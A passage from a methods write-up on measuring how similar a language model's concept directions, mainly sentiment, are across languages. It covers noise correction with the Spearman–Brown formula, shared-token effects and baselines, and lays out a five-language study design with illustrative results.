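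A safer method varies the overlap within one pair of languages, which keeps their relatedness and the model's training data constant. The researcher computes the English–German cosine from the original texts, from texts with half of the unequally distributed shared tokens removed, and from texts with all of them removed. In an illustrative case with C = 0.6 and U = 0.4, reducing S from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0 lowers the cosine from 0.67 to 0.64 to 0.60. If the English–Chinese cosine is 0.55, shared tokens explain 0.07 of the original 0.12 gap, and relatedness, training data and other factors explain the remaining 0.05. Each version should have the same number of texts, because smaller sets give noisier directions.

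Language pairs also need their own baselines. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compares how Wikipedia editions describe the same concept, measuring the distance between two texts as 1 − the cosine similarity of their vectors. It then subtracts the language pair's average distance for about 30 reference concepts with little cultural content. This average was 0.107 for Persian and Indonesian but 0.389 for Hindi and Chinese, so a distance of 0.40 would be unusually large for the first pair but ordinary for the second. Researchers could apply the same subtraction to concept directions, using reference concepts such as negation or number.

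### Correcting a cosine for noise

A low cosine may only mean that one direction is poorly estimated. Suppose each estimated direction is the true direction d plus random noise with an expected squared length N. Its reliability is

r = ‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + N)

If the noise in the two languages is independent, it adds to the lengths of both vectors but not, on average, to their product. The observed cosine is then about cos_true × √(r_A r_B), so the corrected value is

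cos_corrected = cos_observed / √(r_A r_B)

With an observed cosine of 0.45 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, this gives 0.45 / √0.45 ≈ 0.67.

To estimate a reliability, the researcher splits the texts of one language into random halves, computes a direction from each and takes the cosine between them. This value, h, is too low because each half contains only half of the texts. Said and colleagues therefore use the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing:

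r = 2h / (1 + h)

Reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to half-sample cosines of about 0.82 and 0.33. Using the half-sample cosines in place of the reliabilities would raise the corrected cosine from 0.67 to 0.86.

Noise can differ greatly between languages. For native-authored sentiment pairs at the last token, Said and colleagues found half-sample cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba, across four models. The probes still classified Yoruba sentiment better than chance, so good accuracy does not guarantee a stable direction. English refusal directions are much less noisy. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, showed that the expected half-sample cosine is about

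1 / (1 + 4d / (nρ²))

d is the number of coordinates, n is the number of texts in each group (with and without the concept), and ρ is the distance between the two group means divided by the spread of a single coordinate. For refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with d = 1,536 and n = 256, ρ reached 61 and the agreement between the halves was 0.994. If ρ were 10 in a language the model handles poorly, the formula would give an agreement of 0.81.

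The correction has several limits:

- It assumes independent noise, which parallel data violates because the same accidental features recur in every language. In one model, the Hausa direction from round-trip text had a cosine of 0.889 with the native one, and dividing by √(r_A r_B) = 0.814 gives an impossible 1.09.
- A reliable direction can represent the wrong thing. In one model, Yoruba halves agreed at 0.943, but the direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.
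- The result is unstable when a reliability is low. One Yoruba half-sample cosine was 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.30. An illustrative observed cosine of 0.30 with English becomes 0.73 at the estimate and 0.46 at the top of the interval, and the correction is undefined at the bottom.

For Hausa, the corrected cosines between the sentiment directions from native and machine-translated text were 0.53 to 0.77 at the last token in the four models. In each model, the shortfall from 1 was larger than noise would explain. The two sets therefore seem to produce different sentiment directions, but the difference could come from translation or from different examples in the two sets.

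### Random directions and unrelated concepts

In a space with d coordinates, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 coordinates. This threshold is easy to exceed because activations are not spread evenly over the space. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) notes that activations lie in a narrow cone, which inflates raw cosines, and subtracts each language's mean vector before comparing concepts. Taking a difference in means already cancels that mean.

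An unrelated concept is a better baseline. If the English sentiment direction has a cosine of 0.50 with the German sentiment direction and 0.30 with the German direction for an unrelated concept, much of the 0.50 is not specific to sentiment. Boguraev and colleagues used two controls of this kind, testing whether a direction for number agreement affected other constructions and whether it affected unrelated next words, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man" and "The men". A direction specific to agreement should have little effect in either test.

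The baseline and the read-out can both change how a result looks. Karne found that the two Serbian scripts overlapped almost equally in Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, but their overlap exceeded that of unrelated sentences by 0.46 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one. When Karne took the maximum activation over all tokens, overlap exceeded 0.94 in every comparison, even between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, so this read-out could not distinguish the conditions.

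Steering experiments need a comparison with random directions of the same length as the concept direction, added at the same layers. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the monolingual and multilingual sentiment vectors were very similar, but the selection procedure chose partly different layers for them and mostly different neurons within the layers they shared. A difference in their effects could therefore come from the vectors' lengths or where they were applied rather than from their directions. A plain instruction, such as asking for a cheerful answer, is another useful baseline, which the African-languages study lacked for its steering test.

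### A design for sentiment in five languages

The following design estimates how similar a model's sentiment directions are in English, German, Serbian, Hindi and Chinese. All sample sizes and results are illustrative.

1. Choose the model, the read-out positions and the comparisons before collecting any data, and check that the tokenizer reproduces text in all the scripts without loss.
2. Choose 60 everyday topics, such as a hotel stay or a phone repair, a third of them about food. In each language, four native speakers write a pleased and an annoyed message about every topic without seeing the other languages, which gives 240 pairs per language. In the Hausa and Yoruba study, each author covered different topics, so the effects of author and topic were inseparable.
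3. Ask the Serbian authors to write in Cyrillic and convert their messages to Latin letters.
4. Translate the English pairs into the other four languages as a separate, parallel contrast set.
5. Edit each pair so that both messages contain the same names, numbers and Latin abbreviations and have similar lengths. Remove emoji and final punctuation.
6. Calculate J⁺, J⁻ and I for every language pair. For English with German and with Serbian in Latin letters, make a second version of the sets without unequally distributed shared tokens.
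7. Train a wording-only predictor in each language and test it in the others. If the floor is 60% and a transferred probe reaches 90%, the probe recovers (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 75% of the available range, a measure that Garg recommends reporting with the raw score.
8. Use 20 topics to choose the layer where half-sample agreement is highest, rejecting layers where the absolute cosine between the sentiment and sentence-length directions is 0.15 or more, as Said and colleagues did. Keep the other 40 topics, with 160 pairs, for the results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors from 150 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs. Languages the model knows poorly may need more.
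9. Split the 40 topics into halves 100 times. Each time, compute the sentiment direction in one language from one half and in the other language from the other half, so that the two directions have no topics in common. Average the cosines and divide by the square root of the product of the two languages' half-sample agreements. The Spearman–Brown step is unnecessary because the observed cosine also comes from half-samples.
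10. Compute baselines from randomly shuffled sentiment labels and from a direction for food, which needs no further texts.
11. Repeat the measurements with two prompt templates, each with its instruction in the language of the message.
12. Add the English direction while the model answers neutral questions in the other languages, and compare the sentiment of its answers with the effects of random directions of equal length and of a plain instruction to sound pleased.

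Steps 6 and 9 might produce the following results from the native-authored messages.

| Pair | Observed cosine | Half-sample agreements | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, all tokens | 0.55 | 0.82, 0.74 | 0.71 |
| English–German, shared tokens removed | 0.49 | 0.82, 0.74 | 0.63 |
| English–Serbian Latin, shared tokens removed | 0.43 | 0.82, 0.60 | 0.61 |
| English–Serbian Cyrillic | 0.37 | 0.82, 0.48 | 0.59 |
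| English–Hindi | 0.32 | 0.82, 0.43 | 0.54 |
| English–Chinese | 0.41 | 0.82, 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Serbian Latin–Serbian Cyrillic | 0.50 | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.93 |

The observed cosine with English is 0.23 lower for Hindi than for German, but the gap shrinks to 0.09 after correcting for shared tokens and noise. Hindi also looks less similar to English than Chinese does (0.32 compared with 0.41), but the corrected values are almost equal. The observed cosine between the two Serbian scripts is only 0.50, although the messages come from the same authors and differ only in their letters. The correction raises it to 0.93.

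Recalculating these values with one topic left out at a time would show how uncertain they are. With 40 topics, a difference of 0.02, like the one between the two Serbian scripts' cosines with English, would probably be too small to interpret. If the translated messages from step 4 gave a corrected English–Chinese cosine of 0.70 instead of 0.55, the extra 0.15 would measure how much translating from a common English source adds to the similarity.
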